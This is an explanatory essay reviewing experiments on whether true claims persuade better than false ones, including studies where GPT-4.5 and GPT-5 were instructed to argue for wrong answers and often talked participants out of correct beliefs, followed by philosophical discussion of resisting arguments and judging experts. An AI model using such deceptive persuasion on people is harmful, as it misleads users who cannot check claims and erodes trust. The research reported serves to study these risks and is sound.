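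But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies and kept only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions, they reported that participants rated the debunking model 0.23 standard deviations higher than the promoting model. They don't explain the reversal in the main text, and in the discussion they repeat the finding that participants preferred the promoting model.

A rough calculation suggests that both results could be right if participants in Studies 3 and 4 preferred the debunking model by about three quarters of a standard deviation. That would be more than twice the gap in the other direction in the first two studies. One of the reported results may also have the wrong sign. Until someone resolves this, the ratings are poor evidence about whether listeners like truthful arguers more or less than misleading ones.

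People who trusted AI more changed their views more, in both directions. Frequent AI users changed their views less, as did more educated people, though the effect of education was smaller. Political views made no reliable difference.

### Questions with a right answer

Conspiracy theories are an imperfect test of the truth advantage because the true side is nearly always the sceptical one. People may find it easier or harder to accept a dramatic story than to give one up, and that difference could hide an effect of truth or be mistaken for one.

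Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, avoided this by using 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with one right and one wrong answer. One question describes a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asks whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9. People in a pilot study got only 47% of the questions right.

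Participants answered all the questions and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The advisor had instructions to argue for a particular answer and could lie. Participants knew that it might be wrong, but not that it had been assigned an answer to defend. The first four conversations established the advisor's record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

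In Experiment 1, 123 students talked to the language model GPT-4.5. In the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 82% of them when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is no evidence that true claims persuade better. Participants answered 51% of these questions correctly before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

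### Why confident listeners did better

The fifth question in Experiment 1 was one the participant felt unsure about. Participants were more confident about the questions in the earlier conversations, and true claims did better there. To find out why, Jones and colleagues pooled 855 conversations from all four experiments, including only those in which the advisor disagreed with the participant and its record did not show whether it was right.

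| Arguer | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, first conversation | 82% | 60% | 1.4 |
| Language model, last conversation | 81% | 78% | 1.0 |
| Language model, both together | 81% | 71% | 1.1 |
| Human, both together | 59% | 34% | 1.7 |

Participants averaged 90% confidence before the first conversation with a model but only 47% before the last. Jones and colleagues estimated that when a participant was 50% confident, a model succeeded about 83% of the time with a true answer and 82% with a false one. At 90% confidence, the estimates fell to 77% for true answers and 60% for false ones.

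Almost all of the advantage came from participants who were confident and right, because they were harder to talk out of their answer. Confident participants who were wrong changed their answers nearly as often as unsure ones did. This suggests that the participants' own knowledge protected them, so listeners who know little about a subject should expect true claims to persuade them hardly more than false ones. It also fits the results of Costello and colleagues, who chose people who were unsure.

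Confidence alone is a poor guide to whether a listener has that protection. When participants were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time. Suppose a model then talks such a participant out of their answer. The model had a 45% chance of being right before it argued, and the success rates of 77% and 60% raise this only to about 51%. The participant should therefore consider the model about as likely to be wrong as right.

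### How conversation and surrender contributed

The truth advantage also seemed to depend on conversation. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a message naming an answer, with no reasons and no chance to reply. Among those who received no feedback, these messages persuaded people 25% of the time when true and 32% when false in the first four rounds. Full conversations persuaded people 81% of the time when true and 48% when false. Asking questions may have helped participants notice contradictions or weak explanations. However, the evidence is mixed, because the gap between true and false answers was small in the first conversation of that experiment.

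True answers sometimes did better because the model defending the false one gave up. Models abandoned their position in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a true one. Nearly half of these cases came from the sourdough question. Working backwards from a full jar shows that it was half full one day earlier, and models assigned to argue for the false answer, day 5, gave up 54% of the time.

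Only 12 of the 677 model conversations in the pooled analysis ended this way, but removing them pushed the overall truth advantage just below statistical significance. The effect of confidence remained. Jones and colleagues point out that removing them may understate the truth advantage, since a model may have given up because the listener understood the question too well.

The advantage also varied between questions and sometimes favored the false answer. The repeating decimal 0.999… equals 1, but the advisors had more success arguing that it doesn't. The false answer seems obvious, while the true one takes some explaining.

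### Human arguers

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with other participants acting as advisors. In the final conversation, human advisors persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one. GPT-5 persuaded them 78% and 63% of the time. True answers had a larger advantage over false ones with human advisors (32 percentage points) than with GPT-5 (15 points), but this difference was not statistically significant.

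Much of the human advantage appeared when advisors had to argue against their own original answer. They succeeded 74% of the time when the answer they argued for was true and 26% when it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people find it hard, intellectually or socially, to make a good case for something they think is false.

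If so, a human arguer's success is partly evidence of whether the arguer believes the claim. That helps listeners guard against liars, but much less against people who are sincerely wrong.

A similar doubt applies to the language models. They may argue better for the answer they would give if simply asked, which is usually the true one, than for its opposite. If so, the advantage of the true side might disappear or reverse on subjects where a model's default answer is wrong.

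The people in the experiment were also weaker arguers overall, succeeding in 65% of conversations compared with 83% for GPT-5. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall", compared with about 5% for GPT-5. A listener who judged the answer by these explanations might have good reasons to reject it even though it was true.

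### Whether a bad record put listeners on guard

Jones and colleagues also tested whether participants learned to distrust a model that was usually wrong. Participants found out the right answer after each conversation in some experiments but not in others. The table shows how often the model persuaded participants in the fifth conversation.

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
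|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, unsure participants | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, unsure participants | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, confident participants | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, confident participants | 38% | 48% |

Feedback made participants more cautious about a bad advisor. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. The difference in the last row was not statistically significant. In the fifth conversation of Experiment 3, the model always argued for a false answer, and it talked people out of correct answers they had held with 95% confidence on average.

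Participants who received no feedback resisted some of the false claims but didn't conclude that the advisor was unreliable. They seem to have trusted it from the beginning and to have needed someone else to confirm its mistakes before they stopped. Even confirmation did not always help. In Experiment 1, participants who had seen the model fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them accepted its next answer. They also could not tell whether it had made honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

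A good track record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped human advisors. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded people 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations and 55% of the time if it had been right in two. Human advisors with the same records persuaded people 51% and 45% of the time. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisors gained little credit for being right because they often explained the right answers badly.

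### Evidence from paid persuaders, headlines and politics

In *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues compared a language model with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. Both tried to steer quiz takers towards right or wrong answers. The model was better than the humans at both, so greater persuasive skill helped promote wrong answers as well as right ones.

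In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations*, Danry and colleagues (2025) found that misleading explanations of whether news headlines were true changed more minds than honest ones. The misleading explanations were less credible when they were logically invalid, which suggests that people can still catch a faulty step they can see.

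Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with nearly 77,000 participants. They found that models persuade people largely by packing their answers with information, and that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A developer who aims only for persuasiveness may therefore lose accuracy, even without asking for falsehoods. These results don't show that the inaccurate claims were what persuaded people.

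### Limits of the experiments

All these conversations were short, and the experimenters measured belief immediately afterwards. False beliefs may fade faster than true ones as people run into facts that contradict them. An earlier experiment by Costello and two colleagues found that the effect of debunking lasted at least two months. The experiments described here did not measure how long the effect of promotion lasts, because the researchers had an ethical duty to correct false beliefs before participants left.

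Jones and colleagues also asked participants not to look up answers, excluded those who admitted doing so, and paid nothing for correct answers. Someone deciding whether to have an operation would probably try harder and might consult another doctor. That should help true claims persuade where checking is possible, but the results still largely apply to claims the listener has no way to check.

The most important difference from ordinary life may be that the experimenters told the arguers which side to take. This makes the comparison fair, but it means the experiments measure only how persuasive an argument is once somebody makes it. A listener's likelihood ratio also depends on how often people make the argument. If people were twice as likely to argue for a claim when it was true as when it was false, the pooled ratio of 1.1 for language models would double to about 2.3. If a company paid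 for arguments mainly when the facts were against it, the ratio could fall below one, even if each argument were as persuasive as it was in the experiments.

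## Whether to resist an argument you cannot answer

In some of these experiments, false claims convinced unsure listeners about as often as true ones. A listener in that position might do best to ignore arguments they cannot answer. Scott Alexander defends this policy in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He decided that it would be a terrible idea for most people to accept a conclusion whenever someone gives them a valid argument for it, though he had at first agreed with a friend who complained that too few people do.

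When he was young, Alexander read pseudohistory, including *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky, which rewrites the chronology of the ancient Near East. The book seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believhe had been dumb enough to accept Velikovsky. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted him. This went on for several more rounds.

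He stopped believing Velikovsky after reading other crackpots. Some were almost as clever, and each seemed to have an unanswerable case, but their theories contradicted each other. The story of Noah's Flood could not be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit and a meteor strike all at once. So at least some of the arguments that had convinced him were wrong, and he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years learning the subject, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

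In psychology, "learned helplessness" is what happens when an animal finds it can't escape something unpleasant and stops trying. Alexander uses the term for people who have stopped evaluating arguments in some field because they know their evaluations will mislead them.

### The argument for keeping your prior

Alexander's argument has two premises:

1. In this field, arguments for false claims convince me as often as arguments for true ones.
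2. If so, the fact that an argument convinces me is no evidence for its claim.

He concludes that he should go on giving the claim whatever probability he gave it before.

The second premise is Bayes' theorem with a likelihood ratio of one. A listener who finds true and false claims convincing equally often must also find them unconvincing equally often, so she can't treat a weak argument as evidence against a claim. If she ignores every good argument for Atlantis but feels more certain that it never existed after each bad one, she is treating arguments as evidence only when they suit her.

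The premise also covers only the experience of being convinced. She should ignore her feeling that the whole case is coherent, but she can still use anything in the argument that she can check, such as the date of a document.

The first premise is a factual claim about one person and one subject. Alexander applies it to himself only for "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about", and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He thinks the average uneducated person has to be much more careful, because politicians, dishonest businessmen and smooth-talking romantic partners could argue them into anything. He says taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time.

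He offers no evidence for those figures, and they are probably too pessimistic for subjects people know something about. Knowing the right answer gave people some protection in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. So each listener has to estimate how gullible they are in each field.

### A control test for your own judgement

A listener can read arguments for false claims and count how many seem convincing, as Alexander did by accident. This serves as a control, like the placebo group in a drug trial, which shows how many patients would have recovered without the drug.

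A listener who can't check claims can still run such a test by using theories that contradict each other, because she doesn't need to know which ones are false. Suppose she reads ten books, each with a different explanation of the same ancient flood, and seven of them convince her while she is reading them. At most one of the ten is right, so at least six false books convinced her. The lowest possible share of false books that convinced her is six out of nine, or 67%, which would mean that the true theory was among the seven.

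This limits how much her being convinced can count as evidence for a theory. Even if every true theory would convince her, the likelihood ratio would be only 100/67, or about 1.5. If she gave a new theory a 2% chance before reading about it, a convincing book should raise that to 3% at most.

Ten books is a small sample, so she should allow for luck. If false books convince her only 30% of the time, she would still have about a 3% chance of falling for six or more out of nine. At that rate, her ratio could be as high as 3.3, and a convincing book could raise her from 2% to about 6%, which is still too low for her to believe the theory.

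She can also take ten disputed yes-or-no questions and look for the best case on each side. One side of each question is wrong, so if both sides convince her on six questions, at least six of the ten false cases have convinced her. Again, she learns this without finding out any of the answers. Opinions can be this easy to reverse. AI Impacts, a research group, ran a casual survey of how Americans reacted to arguments that AI is dangerous, and a commenter on its blog called it embarrassing how dramatically adding counterarguments "reverses the sign" of the result.

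The test works only if the false arguments are as skilful as the ones she wants to judge. Alexander calls Velikovsky's book a good example of the best pseudohistory has to offer, so seeing through a clumsy pamphlet about Atlantis doesn't show that a reader can see through Velikovsky. She should also decide whether an argument convinces her before she finds out that it is wrong, because its mistakes will seem more obvious afterwards. Her result on arguments about ancient floods is also weak evidence of how well she judges arguments about tax.

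The test is much better at revealing bad judgement than at confirming good judgement. If she resists all nine false arguments, she might still be someone who falls for 28% of such arguments, since a person like that would resist all nine about 5% of the time. To show by the same standard that she falls for fewer than 3%, she would have to resist about a hundred in a row. Hardly anyone has read a hundred skilful arguments for false claims in a single field.

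### Why keeping a prior is not the same as ruling a claim out

Alexander goes further than his argument allows. He says that if someone insists on giving him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense, but refuse to change his mind or "admit even the slightest possibility that you might be right". But someone who gave the claim a 2% chance before hearing the argument should still give it a 2% chance, not 0%. He may have been exaggerating, since in the next paragraph he says only that he should stick with his prior.

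If a listener dismisses 50 unrelated claims that each have a 2% chance of being true, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is true. A listener who gives a true claim no chance at all also can't correct the mistake with later evidence, because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero.

Keeping a prior also makes sense only if it came from a better source than the arguments the listener now ignores. Suppose a man gives Velikovsky's theory a 2% chance, then reads the book and raises his estimate to 50%. Next he reads about learned helplessness and resolves to ignore all further arguments about ancient history. If he keeps his current belief, he will stay at 50% permanently, just because he read the book first. To be consistent, he has to discount the book's argument too, which takes him back to 2%.

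The same reasoning applies to any earlier argument in the field that he accepted only because it sounded good. If he discards those too, he may be left with little more than his parents' or neighbours' beliefs. Alexander says that uneducated people defend themselves by refusing to believe anything that sounds "weird", but that in some circles it sounds weird to say astrology doesn't work. So the policy protects belief in astrology just as well as belief in astronomy. Alexander avoids this problem by taking his prior from professors, which means he has to judge who is trustworthy.

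### What resisting costs when an unpopular claim is true

Suppose a listener hears arguments for 1,000 unpopular claims, 20 of which are true, and finds 70% of the arguments convincing, whether the claims are true or false. If she believes whatever convinces her, she will gain 14 true beliefs and 686 false ones. This would benefit her only if the average true belief did more than 49 times as much good as the average false one did harm. That seems unlikely for most people and subjects, but in medicine the good done by a single discovery might outweigh the harm from a great many mistakes.

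Alexander recognises this drawback. He thinks people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists, homeopaths or followers of Velikovsky, but they are also the only ones who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong. Once they have made their case widely enough, others become willing to consider it. So he is glad that some people, but not most, take strange ideas seriously.

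His evidence about terrorists is thin. He recalls a study that found they were disproportionately well-off and college-educated, and that many were engineers. He suggests that a clever engineer may never have met an argument above his skill level, and so never learned to distrust a really good argument for terrorism. He also mentions another possible explanation, that engineering trains people to see the world in black and white.

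Medicine is a better example, because doctors have a way to accept surprising claims eventually. Alexander once heard someone complain that doctors ignore the most exciting new studies and then, almost immediately afterward, that between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong. If the second complaint is right, doctors have a good reason not to act on new studies right away. They wait until other researchers have repeated the studies and institutions have reviewed them all. If a new treatment works, patients lose something by waiting, but at least somebody is examining it.

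A whole society cannot wait in this way, because somebody has to examine the arguments. Dutilh Novaes (2023) quotes John Stuart Mill's view that wrong opinions gradually yield to facts and arguments, but only if these are "brought before" the mind. She has defended a similar view, but holds that argument improves beliefs only in circumstances that ensure a good-faith exchange, such as those in a community of mathematicians. A listener facing a salesman is not in those circumstances, so she can refuse to be persuaded by him and still want specialists to hear each other out.

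### Why people who have studied an argument tend to believe it

People who resist an argument often hear that they haven't engaged with it, and that almost everyone who has studied it closely accepts it. In *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell explains how such agreement can arise even when the argument's conclusion is false.

People who come across an unusual claim, such as that Sikhism is true, may listen to a first round of arguments. Those who find the arguments too weak lose interest and leave. The rest stay, raise their remaining objections and hear a second round in reply. How strong an argument seems to someone depends partly on how strong it is and partly on chance, so the later rounds reach only people who happened to find the earlier ones convincing. Most of those people end up believing the claim.

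Suppose an argument has ten steps, 80% of the people who hear each step accept it, and anyone who rejects a step stops listening. Of 1,000 people who start, 134 hear the tenth step and 107 accept it. So 80% of the people who heard the whole argument believe its conclusion, even though 89% of those who started rejected one of its steps.

The believers have another reason to feel secure. Each sceptic left because she rejected a step that 80% of people accept, so the believers can truthfully say that most people disagree with her objection. They may not notice that most people object to at least one step.

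All of this can happen whether or not the claim is true. Suppose people accept 85% of the steps towards a true conclusion and 80% of the steps towards a false one. Of those who reach the last step, 85% will believe the true conclusion and 80% the false one, a ratio of only 1.06. Of everyone who started, about 20% will believe the true conclusion and 11% the false one, a ratio of 1.8. So a listener who hears that the people who know an argument best all accept it should ask how many people started on it and what happened to the rest.

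It also helps to know where sceptics gave up on the argument. In Trammell's account, people give up at random points. If most sceptics gave up at the fourth step, that would suggest a real weakness there, and believers could not dismiss that weakness by pointing out how many people accept the step.

People who find a theory unconvincing tend to stop studying it, so agreement among those who continue is weaker evidence for the theory. This also happens with true theories, so it is not evidence against the theory. The best remedy is to ask people who heard the whole case for some reason other than finding it convincing, such as a reviewer paid to read to the end.

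### The dogmatism paradox

Philosophers have discussed a different reason for ignoring an argument: the listener already knows its conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* traces the problem to a lecture Saul Kripke gave at Cambridge in 1972, which Gilbert Harman reported in print the following year. If I know something is true, I know that any evidence against it is misleading. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. So once I know something, I can disregard all future evidence against it.

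Each step sounds reasonable, but the conclusion would let people ignore almost anything. In Roy Sorensen's example, someone knows that his car is in the car park. A reliable colleague, Doug, then says he saw a car just like it being towed. By the reasoning above, the owner can dismiss Doug's report as misleading because the car is in the car park. He can dismiss a phone call from the towing company, and even the empty space where he left the car, for the same reason.

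Harman replied that new evidence can change what a person knows. The owner knew where his car was before Doug spoke, but if he no longer knows it afterwards, he also no longer knows that Doug's report is misleading. Sorensen adds that "if I know this, any evidence against it is misleading" is true but useless, because the owner may stop knowing the first part when the evidence arrives.

Suppose the owner is 95% sure that his car is there. If it is, there is a 1% chance that Doug will report seeing one like it on a tow truck. If it isn't, the chance is 40%. Before Doug says anything, the owner can be 98% sure that *either Doug will make no such report or his report will be misleading*. That figure is high mainly because Doug will probably not report anything, so it doesn't justify ignoring a report he does make. If Doug makes the report, the chance that the car is still there, and that the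 report is therefore misleading, falls from 95% to 32%.

Alexander and the dogmatist may ignore the same argument for different reasons. Alexander ignores it because he can't tell good arguments in that field from bad ones, a reason that applies whether the conclusion is true or false. The dogmatist ignores it because he thinks he knows the conclusion is false. Alexander's reason would not justify ignoring Doug's report, because the report is much more likely if the car has gone than if it hasn't.

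According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists accepted Harman's reply, but it leaves some problems. One is that evidence may be too weak to destroy knowledge. Someone who knows that a coin is fair may see a short run of heads, still know that the coin is fair, and dismiss the run as misleading. Dismissing one run seems harmless, but weak evidence can add up. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 58, and a person who dismissed them one at a time would never notice how strong they are together.

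Rachel Fraser worries about people who become more confident by discarding evidence that doesn't fit. Robert Millikan and Harvey Fletcher measured the electron's charge using tiny charged droplets, and set aside some droplets whose results were far from the plausible range. This made the measurement more precise and helped Millikan win the 1923 Nobel Prize in physics. When the physicist Gerald Holton read the notebooks in 1978, he was dismayed by how many conflicting results Millikan had never reported. A defender could say that good evidence showed which droplets were bad, much as a nearly finished jigsaw shows which pieces belong to another puzzle. But a physicist with the wrong value in mind could also have discarded the droplets whose results didn't fit it.

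The paradox can even seem to show that nobody knows anything, on the grounds that knowledge would permit people to ignore contrary evidence and nothing ever permits that. *Knowledge And Dogmatism* (2013) rejects the first premise and argues that knowledge never permits people to ignore evidence, however much they know.

### Fantl's defence of the closed mind

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Jeremy Fantl accepts the dogmatist's conclusion for at least some cases. He counts people as open-minded about an argument only if they are willing to become less confident in their own view if they spend time on it, find every step compelling and can't find a flaw. He thinks people sometimes shouldn't be open-minded in this sense, even about controversial subjects such as vaccines, global warming and who shot President Kennedy.

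Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, gives a three-step argument that people should disregard an argument they know is misleading. First, a person can know that a controversial claim is true even while facing an argument against it that they cannot fault. For example, Zeno's arguments that nothing moves are hard to refute, but people still know that things move. Second, people should act on what they know, so someone who knows that a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink it. Third, the fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to be moved by it.

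*Let Me Think About It More* (Ballantyne, 2024) discusses the surprising claim that amateurs can sometimes dismiss arguments more easily than experts can. On this view, an amateur should expect to find a technical argument flawless whether it is or not, so failing to find a flaw is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

This is Alexander's reasoning again, and the arithmetic supports it. Suppose an expert and an amateur are both 95% sure that smoking causes cancer, and each reads an article arguing that it doesn't. If the article is right, each has a 95% chance of finding no flaw. If it is wrong, the expert has a 5% chance of missing the flaw and the amateur a 90% chance. If neither finds a flaw, the expert's confidence should drop from 95% to 50%, but the amateur's only to about 94.7%.

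Ballantyne agrees with Fantl that the amateur can dismiss such an article and still know that smoking causes cancer, but he thinks the amateur's confidence should rest on knowing that informed observers agree and that the tobacco industry may have paid for the article. Fantl thinks that in some cases it is enough for a claim to feel obvious. Ballantyne objects that this feeling is reliable only if experience of the relevant facts has trained it, and amateurs usually lack that experience.

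Ballantyne also imagines an amateur who realises that an expert in the same position would have to change her mind, and wonders why laziness should protect his own view. Fantl replies that the amateur can expect an expert to find the mistake in the argument. That seems right if the amateur has good independent grounds for his view, as most people do for believing that the Earth goes round the Sun. But Fantl agrees that if the amateur learns that experts have looked for a mistake and found none, he may no longer know that the argument is misleading.

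The most serious objection is that people often think they know things when they don't. Fantl answers that any true rule can be misapplied. For example, the rule that it is safe to fire an empty gun is true even if someone mistakes a loaded gun for an empty one. He accepts that his book is not a complete guide, because he says little in it about how to tell when you know something.

But people who handle guns learn to treat every gun as loaded, because they sometimes mistake a loaded gun for an empty one. A listener choosing a policy should likewise consider what happens when she applies it to everything she thinks she knows. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were wrong about nearly half of the answers they felt surest of, so ignoring every argument against those answers would have protected almost as many wrong ones as right ones. The questions were difficult, and a larger share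 of the answers would be right on easier subjects, but people would still need a way to tell which subjects are easier.

### Refusing to believe, to act or to listen

Resisting an argument can mean refusing to believe it, act on it, or listen to it, and a good reason for one may be a bad reason for another.

Suppose a neighbour argues that a man's bank is about to fail, and the man cannot answer the argument. He knows nothing about banking, so he keeps his earlier estimate of 2%. It might still be sensible to spend an hour moving some of his savings to another bank, since a small chance of a large loss can justify a small precaution, but it would not be sensible to cash in his pension and buy gold. He can make both decisions without changing his estimate.

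People also often decline to act on arguments they have listened to carefully and cannot fault. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which suggests we may be living in a computer simulation, but has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly. He contrasts this with a man who became a religious fundamentalist because of Pascal's Wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because the possible reward is infinite. Alexander thinks it commendable that even the smartest people he knows do not take certain ideas seriously.

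Refusing to listen is harder to justify. Ballantyne suggests that being open-minded may simply mean being willing to keep thinking about an argument, without committing to any outcome. Fantl doubts that this is enough, because a scholar could study Zeno's paradoxes all her life with no intention of ever doubting that things move. Whether or not we call her open-minded, she can keep listening without being willing to change her mind, and she might learn something about infinity or be able to help a student whom the paradoxes have confused.

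Fantl thinks it is often a bad idea to engage with people in this way, because a listener who pretends she might change her mind is deceptive, and one who admits she won't is likely to offend the other person and achieve nothing. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more optimistic. Her example is a friend who loses his job, spends months at home on social media and starts to repeat the QAnon conspiracy theory. She would try to understand what drew him to it without treating it as possibly true, much as a person can talk to a heroin user without pretending to be undecided about heroin. Fantl agrees this is possible but thinks it takes unusual charm, especially with strangers or online.

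Kripke and Harman mainly discuss people who know they are right. For a listener who isn't sure, the usual case for listening comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who showed in 1967 that gathering evidence is the best policy if it takes almost no time, effort or money. Bob Beddor uses this result to argue that it is irrational even to plan to avoid evidence against one's beliefs. His argument would rule out a loophole Kripke saw in Harman's reply, that a quick-thinking dogmatist can make sure he never hears the evidence that would change what he knows.

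But listening takes time, and Good's result assumes that people give evidence the right weight. The woman who read ten books about the flood knows that a convincing book should raise her confidence in its theory from 2% to about 3%. If she also knows that she will react as though the book's likelihood ratio were 50, she can expect to finish an eleventh book about 50% sure of its theory, so her beliefs would be more accurate if she didn't read it.

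## Judging the arguer instead of the argument

A listener who ignores the arguments in a field still has to start from somebody's opinion, as Alexander did when he sided with the professors of archaeology. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the problem of choosing that person to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

A listener can sometimes easily learn something useful about a speaker without knowing the subject. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a voice nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has some reason to believe the voice. When he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, he can stop believing the descriptions without knowing anything about cars.

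### When the argument makes the arguer irrelevant

A listener who can evaluate an argument has much less need to judge the person making it. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) compares a famous geologist with a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each of whom makes a surprising claim about rocks. At first the listener should trust the geologist far more. But if both then give full arguments that are equally good, and their references check out, the listener should trust the geologist only slightly more.

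Yudkowsky explains this as a chain of causes. True claims tend to have good arguments, and experts believe them because they know those arguments. So an expert's belief is evidence that good arguments exist, and someone who already has the arguments learns little more from it. He compares this to a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. Someone who knows only that it is night might put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, the chance rises to 90%, and knowing that it is night no longer makes a difference.

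Yudkowsky assumes that the listener knows enough to follow the arguments, which are otherwise "just impressive noises". For example, the friend who couldn't tell a correct 100-page proof from a broken one could raise his confidence in the theorem only from 50% to 67%. If a mathematician who never makes mistakes reads the same pages and tells him the proof is correct, he should be certain of the theorem, and if she tells him it is broken, he should drop to 33%. He already had the argument, but he needs her opinion to learn anything more from it. Another mathematician who had already checked the proof would learn nothing from her.

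A listener who can follow every step of an argument still has some reason to care who is making it, because an expert is more likely to know of any evidence against it. Yudkowsky would trust a statement about probability slightly more from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than from himself. But when he found a small algebraic mistake in one of Jaynes's books, he trusted the algebra over Jaynes.

### Goldman's novice and the five signs

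In Goldman's problem, a listener he calls a *novice* hears two experts contradict each other. The novice either has no opinions about the subject or doesn't trust those opinions enough to use them. Much of what the experts say is *esoteric*, meaning the novice can't find out whether it is true.

An argument can still help such a listener in one of two ways. In *direct* justification, the listener has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. In *indirect* justification, the listener infers from the way an expert argues that she knows more than her opponent, and so is more likely to be right. A novice can seldom get direct justification, so Goldman looks for signs of which expert knows more:

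- how well each expert argues and answers the other;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- how people who assess experts rate them, including their degrees and licences;
- whether either has an interest or a bias;
- how often each has been right before.

For each sign, the listener can ask how likely an expert would be to show it if she were wrong.

### Skill in debate

Goldman thinks that when one expert has a reply to every point her opponent makes, and the opponent never answers hers, this is some evidence that she knows more, even if the listener can't judge the replies. He is more doubtful about speed and smoothness, since a practised debater or a well-coached witness can have both without knowing the subject well. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that a confident manner is an especially poor guide where people pay for it, as they do in court.

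Even if the expert who knows more usually wins debates, the listener learns little from who won. Suppose this expert wins 70% of debates, and is right 70% of the time when the two disagree. She then wins and is right in 49% of debates, and the less knowledgeable expert wins and is right in another 9%. The winner is therefore right 58% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. If polish matters more, and the expert who knows more wins only 55% of debates, the winner is right 52% of the time.

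Performance in debate is the weakest of Goldman's signs of expertise because an arguer can improve it without learning anything about the subject. Gorgias could beat a doctor in front of the Assembly without knowing any medicine, but he would find it much harder to acquire a record of curing people. Whether listeners judge better after hearing two opponents than after hearing one arguer is a separate question.

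### When agreement among experts adds nothing

A listener might instead side with whichever expert has more colleagues who agree with her. Goldman objects that the colleagues may all be repeating one person. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone.

Suppose an expert accepts 80% of true claims in her field and 20% of false ones, so that her belief has a ratio of 4. A listener who gave a claim a 20% chance should raise that to 50% on learning that she believes it. The value of a second expert's agreement depends on how often he would have agreed with her if she were wrong:

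| How the second expert reached his view | Agrees with her if the claim is true | Agrees with her if it is false | Combined ratio | Listener's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies her every time | 100% | 100% | 4 | 50% |
| Copies her 40% of the time, at random | 40% | 40% | 4 | 50% |
| Looks for flaws in her reasons | 90% | 60% | 6 | 60% |
| Does his own separate research | 80% | 20% | 16 | 80% |

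The second row shows that an expert's agreement can add no evidence even if he doesn't always follow the other expert. Goldman calls someone a *non-discriminating reflector* if he is just as likely to share another expert's belief when it is false as when it is true. But an expert who learned of a claim from a colleague can still add evidence if he would have noticed a mistake.

Experts can also fail to be independent without copying each other. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two ways to tell the sex of a chicken, by how it moves its head or by how it struts. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. Dawn uses the first method and says that a chicken is female. Millions of people use the second and say it is male. An onlooker should still consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions are all reporting the result of a single test. Doctors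 who learned the same rule from the same textbook may be in a similar position.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that opinions can add something even when they are not independent. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe his example of people who repeat whatever a certain weather forecaster says. These people may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, and if so, their choice to follow this one is evidence that he is reliable.

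The arithmetic supports Coady, within limits. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or a fraud who is right half the time. If the listener thought cold weather was as likely as not, hearing him forecast it should raise the listener's confidence in cold to 70%. Suppose the listener then meets a follower who tried several forecasters before choosing this one, and that such people stay with a good forecaster 80% of the time and with a fraud 20% of the time. The forecaster is then probably good, and the listener should be 82% confident that tomorrow will be cold. More followers who chose independently could raise this further, but never above 90%, because even a good forecaster is wrong one time in ten.

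Barnett's account helps settle the dispute because he holds that agreement counts only to the extent that the listener could not have predicted it. A listener who has just discovered that the follower trusts this forecaster has learned something. If she already knew about his trust and took it into account, she could have predicted that he would repeat today's forecast, so hearing him repeat it adds nothing.

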